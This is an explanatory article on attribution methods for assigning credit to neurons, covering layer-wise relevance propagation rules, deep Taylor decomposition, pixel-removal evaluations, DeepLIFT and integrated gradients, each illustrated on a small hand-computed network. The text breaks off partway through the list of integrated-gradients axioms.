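# Layer-wise relevance propagation and other attribution methods for assigning credit to individual neurons

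## What it means to give credit to a neuron

Attribution methods split the output of a neural network into shares, one for each input or internal unit. Each share, or attribution, is a score for how much that unit contributed to one output. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes the task as assigning "credit or blame" to the inputs, and the same arithmetic can score the units inside the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, divides the output backwards through the network, layer by layer. Other methods use derivatives, comparisons with a reference input, averages from game theory, or learned masks. Most of this work aims to explain what a network did. Some researchers have also used the scores to decide which parts of a network to change, at first alongside the usual training procedure and later in place of it. Whether one score can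 both explain a network and guide changes to it depends on what "credit" means.

### Networks and backpropagation

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each connection between two neurons has a numerical weight. A neuron multiplies each value it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products (often with a constant, called the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes on to the next layer. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer has a feed-forward block with a nonlinear function between two linear steps, and the hidden units in that block are called MLP (multilayer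 perceptron) neurons.

Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the weights, and gradient descent changes each weight by a small amount, opposite in sign to its derivative.

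In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) showed how to compute all the derivatives in two passes. The forward pass computes the activations from input to output. The backward pass starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time. To find the derivative for a hidden neuron's activation, it multiplies the derivative for the incoming sum of each neuron it feeds by the connecting weight, then adds up the results. The derivative for a weight is the derivative for the receiving neuron's incoming sum times the activation arriving through that connection.

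This procedure was needed because training data give the right answer for the output neuron but never for a hidden one. The credit assignment problem is working out which parts of a system were responsible for a result, so that they can be changed. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, compares it to asking which moves won or lost a game of chess. He distinguishes between identifying the neurons that contributed most to a successful decision and identifying the parameters whose change would most improve performance, and considers the second more useful for learning. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, use a definition close to the second sense, in which credit assignment attributes changes in an objective, a reward or a prediction error to internal variables and parameters. Their survey finds that the largest networks still train by backpropagation or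 closely related methods. Credit can also be spread over time, when a reward arrives many steps after the action that earned it. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) treats this temporal problem as separate from structural credit assignment, for which it considers backpropagation the standard solution.

### A network small enough to score by hand

The following network has two inputs, three hidden neurons, one output and no biases.

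- inputs: x1 = 1, x2 = 2
- a = ReLU(2·x1 + x2) = ReLU(4) = 4
- b = ReLU(−x1 + 2·x2) = ReLU(3) = 3
- c = ReLU(x1 − x2) = ReLU(−1) = 0
- output: o = a − b + 2c = 4 − 3 + 0 = 1

Sensitivity measures how much the output would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly. It is the derivative of the output o with respect to the activation, which here equals the neuron's weight to the output. Contribution measures how much of the present output came through the neuron. For a connection from neuron i to neuron j, it is the weight times the incoming activation, z_ij = w_ij a_i. Ablation sets a neuron to zero, or to another fixed value, and measures the change in the output. Here, removing a changes the output from 1 to −3, removing b changes it to 4, and removing c leaves it at 1.

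| Hidden neuron | Activation | Sensitivity | Contribution | Ablation effect (old output minus new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| b | 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron c has the highest sensitivity but contributes nothing. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity addresses the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", while contribution addresses the more basic question of what makes it a car. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, say that a feature contributes strongly if it is present, meaning that it differs from its reference value, and the output is sensitive to it. Neuron c meets only the second condition. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) distinguishes the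 two by their sums, since attributions should add up to roughly the output and gradients need not. The contributions 4, −3 and 0 do add up to the output of 1, while the sum of the sensitivities, 2, has no particular meaning.

Activation alone is also a poor guide to a neuron's contribution. Neuron b, for example, is strongly active but pushes the output down. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, make the same point about the image classifier ResNet-50, where ReLU activations are never negative but contributions can be positive or negative.

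Contribution and ablation agree in the table because the output is a plain weighted sum of a, b and c. They no longer agree for the inputs, which reach the output through a layer of ReLUs. The derivative of o with respect to x1 is 3, with 2 coming through a, 1 through b, and nothing through c, which is off. For x2 it is 1 − 2 = −1. Multiplying each input by its derivative, a method called input times gradient, gives x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of −2. These scores also add up to the output, 1. Montavon and colleagues explain that this happens because scaling all the inputs of a ReLU network without biases by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, and for such functions the products sum exactly to the output.

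Setting x2 to zero gives a = 2, b = 0 and c = 1, and raises the output from 1 to 4. The ablation effect is therefore −3, whereas input times gradient gave −2. They differ because the derivative of −1 holds only while the same neurons stay on. As x2 falls from 2 to 1, the output rises by 1. Below 1, neuron c switches on and the output rises three times as fast, until b switches off at 0.5 and the rate returns to its earlier value. Lowering x1 to zero causes no such change, and its ablation effect is 3, equal to its input-times-gradient score. The two ablation effects sum to zero but the output is 1, so no set of input scores could both add up to the output and match both ablation effects.

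Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, measured how far such scores diverge in a trained network. They trained a network with three hidden ReLU layers to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation model of chaos, and computed the scores of several methods at 500 points. Sensitivities were nearly uncorrelated with the group of scores that includes input times gradient and LRP (correlations from −0.08 to 0.02), and the correlation reached at most 0.35 when the signs of the scores were ignored. This three-input system is much simpler than an image classifier, but its known equations let them build a separate reference for each family of methods. They conclude that the families measure different things and do not approximate one true explanation.

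The effect of removing a unit also depends on what replaces its activation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, from mean ablation, which sets it to the unit's average over a dataset. Zero is simpler, but the rest of the network may rarely receive that value from the unit. Activation patching instead uses the unit's activation from a run on another input. For example, neuron c has an activation of 1 when x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. Copying that value into the original run raises the output from 1 to 3, an effect of 2, whereas zero ablation of c had no effect. Both results are correct for the replacement used. Faithfulness, the usual standard for attributions, is how well the scores predict the effects of actually changing the units, so it also depends on the kind of change.

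### Explaining an output and changing it

Suppose the correct output for this input is 3. If the loss is half the squared error, it equals 2, and its derivative with respect to o is −2. Multiplying that derivative by each incoming activation gives the derivatives for the three output weights, which are −8 for a, −6 for b and 0 for c. A gradient step of size 0.01 moves a's weight from 1 to 1.08 and b's from −1 to −0.94. It also adjusts the weights from the inputs to a and b. After the step, the output is about 1.70 and the loss is about 0.84.

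If the right output is 1 instead, the loss and all its derivatives are zero, so there is nothing to change. The contributions are 4, −3 and 0 in both cases, because they describe how the network arrived at its output, which doesn't depend on the target. Unlike a training rule, an explanation therefore doesn't need the target.

Multiplying the contributions by the error takes the target into account, but it doesn't determine how to change the weights. For a weight w_i into the output, the derivative of the loss is (o − target) × a_i, while the contribution is w_i × a_i. Suppose the output is too low and neuron b has a contribution of −3. Lowering its weight to −1.06 because that score is negative makes the output worse, while weakening the connection to −0.94 makes it better. Using the score therefore requires a rule for turning it into a weight change, and a justification for that rule. Even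 if the rule picks the better direction, a change proportional to the contribution has a factor of w_i that the gradient lacks. Strong connections then change most, and a connection with a weight of zero never changes, even when it comes from a very active neuron and a small positive weight would correct the error.

The gradient is useful for training because, where it is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers the loss on the examples that produced it. This guarantee is modest. In the example, an activation of 1 at c would bring the output to exactly 3, but backpropagation doesn't change c's weights, because c is off and a slight change to its incoming weights does not turn it on. Contribution scores also give c no credit, and they don't come with the gradient's guarantee. Anyone who trains a network by passing a reward back along its contributions, as some researchers have done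 since 2023, has to show separately that changing whatever contributed improves the result.

### The neuron as a unit of credit

A neuron may also be the wrong unit to score. Dreyer and colleagues (2024), whose results appear in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), found a neuron in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 that was highly active for both lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Such neurons are called polysemantic. If one gets a high average score over many images, the score doesn't show which of its concepts was responsible, and a weight change that improves the network's handling of clocks may worsen its handling of locks. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) attributes polysemanticity to superposition, in which a network represents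 many concepts as combinations of neuron activations, so that single neurons seldom match single concepts.

It is hard to say how common it is for a neuron to have more than one meaning. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of concepts spread over many units back to Hinton's work in 1986, but they also mention studies from 2015 and 2016 that found single neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets or line length. Some neurons appear to have several meanings only because of how meaning is measured. For example, a neuron that fires for both a river "bank" and a high-street "bank" can seem to have two meanings when it detects one word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that in the language model GPT-2, 67.3% of the neurons that detect a particular word form do not distinguish between its senses, and only 0.1% clearly select one.

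Conversely, several neurons can share one function. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was mirror-symmetric. Its two hidden neurons ended up with incoming weights that were identical except for opposite signs. Both neurons stay off when the pattern is symmetric, and any other pattern turns one of them on, which suppresses the output. So for a given asymmetric pattern, one neuron gets practically all the (negative) credit, although it takes both to detect asymmetry in general. When neurons are redundant, removing them one at a time can make all of them look unimportant.

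Melander and colleagues found a related pattern at a larger scale. They grouped the channels of ResNet-50 by how their contributions varied together, where a channel is a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image. The groups corresponded to image classes more closely than single channels did. Ablating the 2% of channels identified from two of these groups greatly reduced accuracy on the class "black widow" and left accuracy on other classes largely intact.

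Another problem is that ranking neurons from successive layers together can count the same effect twice. In the example network, the input scores of 3 and −2 account for the whole output, and so do the hidden scores of 4, −3 and 0. A single ranking of all five would credit both x1 and the neurons that carry its effect for the same contribution. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) encounters this problem when ranking MLP neurons across layers. One scoring method can credit both an upstream neuron and the downstream neuron that mediates the same effect. The alternative underweights neurons whose contributions depend on later MLP processing, and the paper finds no clearly unbiased choice.

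Arora and colleagues argue instead that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for circuits, small sets of internal components that are enough to produce a given behaviour, for making a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons in the model's feed-forward (MLP) blocks reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly when the other MLP neurons were held at their average values. Circuits made of features that a separate network had learned to extract were about the same size. The sentences came from simple templates, which is a favourable case. The circuits were also about a hundred times smaller when activations inside the MLP blocks were counted as neurons than when the blocks' outputs were.

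## 2015 to 2017: layer-wise relevance propagation and its rules

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to measure how much each pixel in a single image counted for or against a classifier's decision. The method also produces scores for neurons as a by-product. Several earlier papers had used sensitivity maps, which score each pixel by the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to that pixel.

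Bach and colleagues considered classifiers whose output is positive when an object is present and negative when it is absent, so an output of zero means complete uncertainty. They wanted to explain why the output differed from zero, and they had two objections to using derivatives for this. First, the derivative at a given image is not directly related to the size of the output there. Second, following the derivative may not lead to a nearby image with an output of zero, because it may lead to a local optimum where the output still has the same sign.

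*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares a sensitivity map with an LRP map for a photograph of a scooter. The sensitivity map highlights stretches of empty street, whereas the LRP map highlights only scooter-like structures.

### The backward pass

LRP takes a trained network and one input, and leaves the weights unchanged. It has five steps.

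1. Run the network forwards and store every activation.
2. Set the relevance of the output neuron equal to the output. If the network has several classes, choose one and use its score before the softmax, the final function that turns scores into probabilities.
3. Divide the relevance R_j of each neuron j among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij. Neuron i gets (z_ij / z_j) R_j, where z_j is the sum of all the contributions to j.
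4. Add up what each neuron i receives from the layer above: R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 one layer further down, until the relevance reaches the input.

In the example network the output is 1, so the output neuron starts with a relevance of 1. Because z_j is also 1 here, the relevances of a, b and c equal their contributions, 4, −3 and 0. Both inputs contribute 2 to neuron a, so each gets half of its relevance, which is 2. Neuron b receives −1 from x1 and 4 from x2, a total of 3. Its relevance is −3, so x1 gets (−1/3) × (−3) = 1 and x2 gets (4/3) × (−3) = −4. x1 gets a positive share because it reduces the activation of a neuron that lowers the output. Neuron c has no relevance to pass on. In total, x1 gets 3 and x2 gets −2.

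The scores in each layer add up to the output, 1. Bach and colleagues made this conservation property the defining constraint of LRP and treated the formula in step 3 as one solution among many. The constraint is weak on its own. Montavon, Bach and colleagues point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) that a method could satisfy it by giving every pixel the same share, or by giving everything to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues give another counterexample, which distributes relevance in proportion to the size of each contribution and ignores the sign. In the example network, a would get 4/7 and b would get 3/7. These scores add up to 1, but b's score is positive even though b lowers the output.

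The explanation also depends on the class chosen in step 2. When Bach and colleagues analyzed a handwritten 4, the blank space at the top of the digit received strong positive relevance starting from the score for "4", but negative relevance starting from the score for "9". A 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop.

Bach and colleagues used the relevances of hidden neurons only as a step toward computing those of the pixels, but the procedure gives every neuron a score without extra computation. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) describes the same property in a text classifier, where the relevances in each intermediate layer add up to the class score.

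### Rules for dividing relevance

The formula in step 4 later became known as LRP-0. Its weak point is the division by z_j. When the positive and negative contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, z_j is close to zero and the shares become very large. If b had an activation of 3.9, the output would be 0.1, and a would get 40 times the output neuron's relevance while b would get −39 times.

In that case the scores would still be 4 and −3.9, because the relevance to be divided would also have shrunk to 0.1. But a bias can keep the relevance large even when the contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a hidden neuron receives contributions of 2 and −1.99 and is active mainly because of a bias of 5. If its relevance is 5 and z_j leaves out the bias, LRP-0 divides by 0.01 and passes down scores of 1,000 and −995. Even without a bias, a small output can be divided into large scores of opposite sign,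 which make a heatmap hard to read.

**LRP-epsilon** adds a constant to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j

The constant keeps the denominator away from zero, but it also absorbs some relevance. With ε = 1, the denominator at the example's output is 2 instead of 1, so a gets 2, b gets −1.5, and half of the relevance disappears. A neuron with a z_j of 100 would lose only about 1%. The rule therefore mainly reduces the relevance passed back through neurons whose inputs cancel. On a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Bach and colleagues found that ε = 0.01 gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance, and that larger values reduced both. They describe their explanation of this effect as qualitative and say they checked it on a small number of images.

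**LRP-alpha-beta** treats positive and negative contributions separately. With z⁺ for the positive part of a contribution and z⁻ for the negative part, the rule is

R_i = Σ_j (α·z⁺_ij / Σ_i′ z⁺_i′j − β·z⁻_ij / Σ_i′ z⁻_i′j) · R_j, with α − β = 1

Contributions of opposite sign can no longer cancel in the denominator, and no relevance has to be absorbed. With α = 2 and β = 1, neuron a gets 2 and neuron b gets −1. The two constants fix the balance of positive and negative relevance in advance, however strong the negative contributions are. Bach and colleagues require α + β = 1, so they write the same setting as α = 2, β = −1. Samek and colleagues recommend this setting for its sharp heatmaps and report that it works well for a wide range of networks.

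The rule conserves relevance only where a neuron receives contributions of both signs. Both inputs contribute positively to neuron a, so the formula with α = 2 would pass down twice the relevance a received. An implementation has to handle neurons like a separately, for example by setting α to 1 and β to 0.

**The z-plus rule** uses α = 1 and β = 0 everywhere, which leaves

R_i = Σ_j z⁺_ij / Σ_i′ z⁺_i′j · R_j

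If the output is positive, no neuron gets a negative score, and no score can exceed the output. But negative contributions get no relevance, so in the example a gets 1 and b gets 0. Later tests showed that discarding negative contributions can cause more serious problems in deep networks.

**LRP-gamma**, a later addition, lies between LRP-0 and z-plus. It increases the positive weights by a factor and leaves the negative ones as they are:

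R_i = Σ_j a_i(w_ij + γw⁺_ij) / Σ_i′ a_i′(w_i′j + γw⁺_i′j) · R_j

When γ = 0, this rule is LRP-0. As γ grows, it approaches the z-plus rule, provided activations are never negative. At the example's output, a gets 4(1 + γ)/(1 + 4γ) and b gets −3/(1 + 4γ).

The table applies each rule in both layers of the example network. Neuron c gets 0 under every rule. The alpha-beta row uses α = 1 and β = 0 for neuron a.

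| Rule | a | b | Hidden sum | x1 | x2 | Input sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 1 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.175 | −0.7 | 0.475 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 1.625 | −0.625 | 1 |
| z-plus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Input x2 receives negative relevance under four of the rules and positive relevance under z-plus. Conservation can't show which sign is right, because z-plus and LRP-0 both satisfy it.

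Researchers often use different rules in different layers. Near the output, a moderate ε keeps the positive and negative signs that mark evidence for and against a class. In lower layers, where many small contributions cancel, a rule that treats positive contributions separately gives steadier scores. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer at the top and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the choice of a rule for each layer as part of applying the method. Samek and colleagues had already concluded in 2016 that no single rule suits all models and datasets. Being able to choose the rules helps with unusual networks, but it also means that two people can apply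 "LRP" to the same network and get different scores.

### Why LRP-0 equals input times gradient

The input relevances of 3 and −2 are the same as the input-times-gradient scores for this network. The two methods give the same scores in any ReLU network without biases if every layer uses LRP-0. To prove this, let g_j be the derivative of the output with respect to the activation of neuron j. We can show that R_j = a_j g_j for every neuron by working backwards from the output.

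- At the output, the relevance is o and the derivative of o with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds.
- Suppose it holds for one layer. An active ReLU neuron without a bias has an activation equal to z_j, so R_j / z_j = g_j. Putting this into LRP-0 gives R_i = Σ_j z_ij g_j = a_i Σ_j w_ij g_j, where the sum covers the active neurons.
- By the chain rule, Σ_j w_ij g_j over the active neurons is g_i, because an active ReLU has a slope of 1 and an inactive one has a slope of 0. Therefore R_i = a_i g_i, and the claim holds for the layer below.

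Inactive neurons contribute zero to both sides of the equality, since they have no relevance to pass on and their slope is zero. The equality holds for hidden neurons as well as inputs, so ordinary backpropagation is enough to compute all the LRP-0 scores in such a network.

It also means that LRP-0 inherits the problems of gradients. Samek, Arras and colleagues write in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the gradients of very deep networks are so irregular that explanations based on them are systematically noisy. They add that input times gradient implicitly compares the input with a point near zero, which is usually far from the input, and that this produces spurious negative scores. Any advantage of LRP over input times gradient in these networks must therefore come from the other rules.

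When neurons have biases, the input scores can't both equal input times gradient and conserve relevance. If neuron a had a bias of 1, its activation would be 5, the output would be 2, and a's relevance would be 5. Bach and colleagues include the bias in z_j, so each input gets 2 from a and the remaining 1 stays with the bias. The input scores are still 3 and −2, equal to input times gradient, but they add up to 1 instead of 2. If z_j leaves out the bias, each input gets 2.5 from a. The scores become 3.5 and −1.5, which add up to the output but no longer equal input times gradient.

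Other activation functions break the equality in a different way. The gradient uses the slope of the function at z_j, while LRP-0 uses the activation divided by z_j. These are equal for an active ReLU but not for the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. At z_j = 2 its activation is about 0.96, so LRP-0 uses 0.48, while the slope is only about 0.07. A strongly active neuron that has nearly levelled off therefore keeps much of its relevance, although a small change in its input would hardly change its output. Bach and colleagues trained digit classifiers with both functions and found that the heatmaps were similar.

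LRP can handle functions that have no derivative, but it needs a weighted sum to divide up. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) extended LRP to layers that scale down an activation when its neighbours are strong. Rules for recurrent networks and transformers, which multiply activations together, came later.

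### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues left open whether there was a mathematical justification for dividing relevance in proportion to contributions. Montavon and colleagues proposed one in 2015, and the journal version of their paper appeared in 2017. It rests on the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its value at that point plus, for each input, the derivative there times the distance moved. If the function is zero at the reference point x̃, the expansion splits the output into one term per input:

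f(x) ≈ Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

A root is a point where the function is zero. For an image classifier, a good root is the same image with only the object removed. The terms then show which pixels of the object produced the score. Finding such a root for a whole network takes a slow search that may fail. Bach and colleagues had considered this approach and noted that the nearest root can look the same to a human as the original image, so the difference between them explains little.

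Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding one neuron at a time. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below and finds a root of that function. The terms of the Taylor expansion around that root are the relevances passed down, so the choice of root determines the propagation rule.

The z-plus rule, for example, comes from lowering only the inputs that contribute positively until the neuron's relevance reaches zero. At the output of the example network, a falls from 4 to 3 while b stays at 3 and c at 0. The term for a is 1 × (4 − 3) = 1, and the term for b is −1 × (3 − 3) = 0. Neuron b gets no relevance because its value at the reference point is the same as in the actual run. If the reference point were zero for all three neurons, the terms would be 4, −3 and 0, which are the LRP-0 scores. The two rules give b different scores because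 they compare the present activations with different reference points.

Montavon and colleagues derived three rules, each for a different range of allowed inputs.

- If inputs can take any value, the nearest root in straight-line distance gives the **w²-rule**: R_i = Σ_j (w_ij² / Σ_i′ w_i′j²) R_j.
- If inputs can't be negative, as is the case after a ReLU, the search described above gives the **z-plus rule**.
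- If each input lies between a lowest value l_i ≤ 0 and a highest value h_i ≥ 0, as pixels do, the search gives the **z-B rule**. It replaces z_ij in LRP-0 with z_ij − l_i w⁺_ij − h_i w⁻_ij, in both the numerator and the denominator.

Suppose neuron a has a relevance of 1 to divide between inputs x1 and x2, whose weights are 2 and 1. The w²-rule gives them 0.8 and 0.2, in proportion to their squared weights. The z-plus rule gives 0.5 each. The z-B rule gives about 0.57 and 0.43 if the lowest possible input is −1, because it measures each input from that value instead of from zero.

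The derivation requires biases to be zero or negative, which guarantees that a root exists. It also requires relevances to be positive, and Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the model contains no contradictory evidence. Neuron b violates that assumption because it lowers the output.

Deeper networks require the further assumption that a neuron's relevance equals its activation times a factor that stays nearly constant when the activations below it change. The justification is that the factor depends on any one lower neuron only through sums over many neurons, which dilute that neuron's influence. Later mathematical accounts of the rules examined this approximation critically.

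Montavon and colleagues tested conservation on images containing two handwritten digits. They trained a network with 400 hidden neurons to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. A standard Taylor expansion at an approximate nearest root lost a large part of the relevance, whereas the pixel scores from deep Taylor decomposition added up to the output. Because the rules guarantee this sum, the result confirms the mathematics but gives little evidence about whether the right pixels got the relevance.

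They also applied the method to two networks trained on ImageNet, with the z-B rule in the first layer and z-plus in the layers above. They treated the networks' positive biases, which the theory excludes, as extra neurons, and skipped the normalisation layers, which it does not cover. The heatmaps covered whole objects. The theory motivated the rules for networks of this kind but did not strictly justify them.

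### Pixel-removal tests

To check whether the relevance scores were right, researchers changed the pixels with the highest scores and watched the output. If a heatmap marks the pixels that matter, the network's score for the class should fall quickly.

Bach and colleagues first tested their relevance scores this way on handwritten digits, using a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons and an accuracy of 99.2%. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and they flipped a pixel by reversing its sign. The prediction for the true class fell sharply when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and much more slowly when they started with pixels that scored close to zero. In a separate run on 1,011 threes, they flipped only high-scoring pixels outside the digit, and the threes turned into eights. Relevance on blank parts of an image can therefore be correct, which makes agreement with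 an object's outline a poor test of a heatmap.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections: SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes, and ILSVRC2012, a part of ImageNet. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random colours, starting with the most relevant. After 100 squares they had replaced 15.7% of the image, and they repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Their measure was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the drop in the class score averaged over all steps and images:

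AOPC = average over images of [1/(L + 1)] · Σ_k [f(original) − f(after k squares)], for k = 0 to L

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity maps and with deconvolution, which passes the output signal back through the network's filters and discards negative signals. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. On SUN397, sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. They attribute this to the classifier, which was trained on MIT Places and so had unreliable derivatives on images from another source. LRP heatmaps were also simpler, as measured by file size. As PNGs, they averaged about 154 kilobytes, compared with 177 to 183 for sensitivity maps.

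The result is good evidence that LRP finds influential pixels better than sensitivity does. It is weaker evidence for the rules themselves, because the test did not include input times gradient. One of the LRP settings was the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01, which is close to LRP-0 and so should nearly match input times gradient, apart from the effects of biases and normalisation layers. Some of LRP's advantage may therefore have come from multiplying by the input. The group that developed LRP also designed the test, although they point out that it does not depend on conservation.

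Binder and colleagues used a similar test to compare the rules. They replaced single pixels with random colours and measured the area under the curve of the falling score, where lower is better. On 5,000 small CIFAR-10 images, the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 scored 37.10 and the alpha-beta rule with β = 1 scored 56.13. Their new treatment of normalisation layers lowered these scores to 35.47 and 53.82. With this treatment, the order from best to worst on ImageNet and MIT Places was ε = 1, ε = 0.01, ε = 100, β = 1 and β = 0.

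The last of these, β = 0, is the z-plus rule, so the rule with the theoretical derivation ranked last. On ImageNet it scored about 50 points below β = 1. The alpha-beta setting that Samek and colleagues recommended for its sharp heatmaps also did worse than every epsilon setting. Neither an attractive heatmap nor a mathematical derivation was therefore a good guide to which rule would find the most influential pixels.

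All of these experiments changed pixels, and none removed a hidden neuron to compare the effect with its relevance. A rule that scores pixels well may not score hidden neurons well. In the example network, removing b raises the output by 3. LRP-0 gives b a matching relevance of −3, but the alpha-beta rule gives it −1 and z-plus gives it 0. Someone who used z-plus to find neurons that could be removed without changing the output would choose b along with c.

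## 2017 to 2020: baselines, paths and Shapley values for hidden neurons

LRP gives the silent neuron c no relevance, because none of the output came through it. In 2017 two groups proposed instead dividing up the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on a reference input, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that people already assign blame this way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause.

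Deep Taylor decomposition also used reference points, but chose one for each neuron separately. A baseline is a complete input, so running the network on it gives every neuron a reference activation at once.

In the example network, the baseline (1, 0) keeps x1 and sets x2 to zero. As in the earlier ablation of x2, this gives a = 2, b = 0, c = 1 and an output of 4, which leaves a change of −3 to share out.

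### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which works backwards through the network like LRP but passes down differences between each unit's activation and its reference activation, the value it takes on the baseline input. The contributions of the units in a layer must add up to the difference between the output and its reference value.

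At a weighted sum, each incoming unit contributes its weight times its Δ, and the bias cancels. In the example network, Δa = 2, Δb = 3 and Δc = −1, so the contributions are 2, −3 and −2, which add up to −3.

At a nonlinear function such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the derivative used in an ordinary backward pass with a multiplier, the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. The sum entering b rises from −1 to 3 while b's activation rises from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is 3/4. The sum entering c falls from 1 to −1 while c's activation falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/2. Multiplying by the weights along each route gives x2 a multiplier of 1 through a, −1.5 through b and −1 through c, for a total of −1.5. Since x2 changed by 2, its score is −3, which is the whole change in the output. Input times gradient gave −2.

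Finite differences also avoid sudden jumps in the scores. When the input to a ReLU with a bias of −10 rises just above 10, the output is still nearly zero, but under input times gradient the input's score jumps from 0 to just over 10 and the bias's score from 0 to −10. DeepLIFT gives the input a score near zero.

The Rescale rule can assign credit misleadingly when two units must act together. Shrikumar and colleagues built the function min(i1, i2) out of a ReLU and found that the rule gives all the credit to the smaller input. Their alternative, RevealCancel, splits the change entering a nonlinear function into a positive and a negative part. It measures the effect of adding each part before and after the other and averages the two results, which gives each input of the min function half the credit. They tested the rules on a network that detected binding patterns for two proteins in simulated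 DNA. For the output that indicated both patterns were present, input times gradient, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally missed one of the patterns. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

### Integrated gradients and its axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient but collected it along a path. Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the derivative on the way:

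IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

On the path from (1, 0) to (1, 2), the derivative with respect to x2 is −3 between x2 = 0.5 and x2 = 1, and −1 elsewhere. The average is −1.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x2 gives x2 an attribution of −3. Input x1 gets an attribution of 0 because its value did not change.

If the baseline is (0, 0), no neuron in this network switches on or off along the path, so integrated gradients equals input times gradient. The scores are then 3 for x1 and −2 for x2. Whether x1 gets 3 or 0 therefore depends only on the baseline.

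In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral to within about 5%. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and at the baseline, and using more points if they do not.

They chose the method for its formal properties because they could not devise an experiment that separated a bad attribution from a badly behaved model. In pixel-removal tests, for instance, the score may drop only because the network has never seen such damaged images. They list these requirements:

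- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Gradients fail this. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but its derivative at 2 is zero.
- **Completeness:** the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- **Dummy:** a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores.
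- **Symmetry:** two features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.

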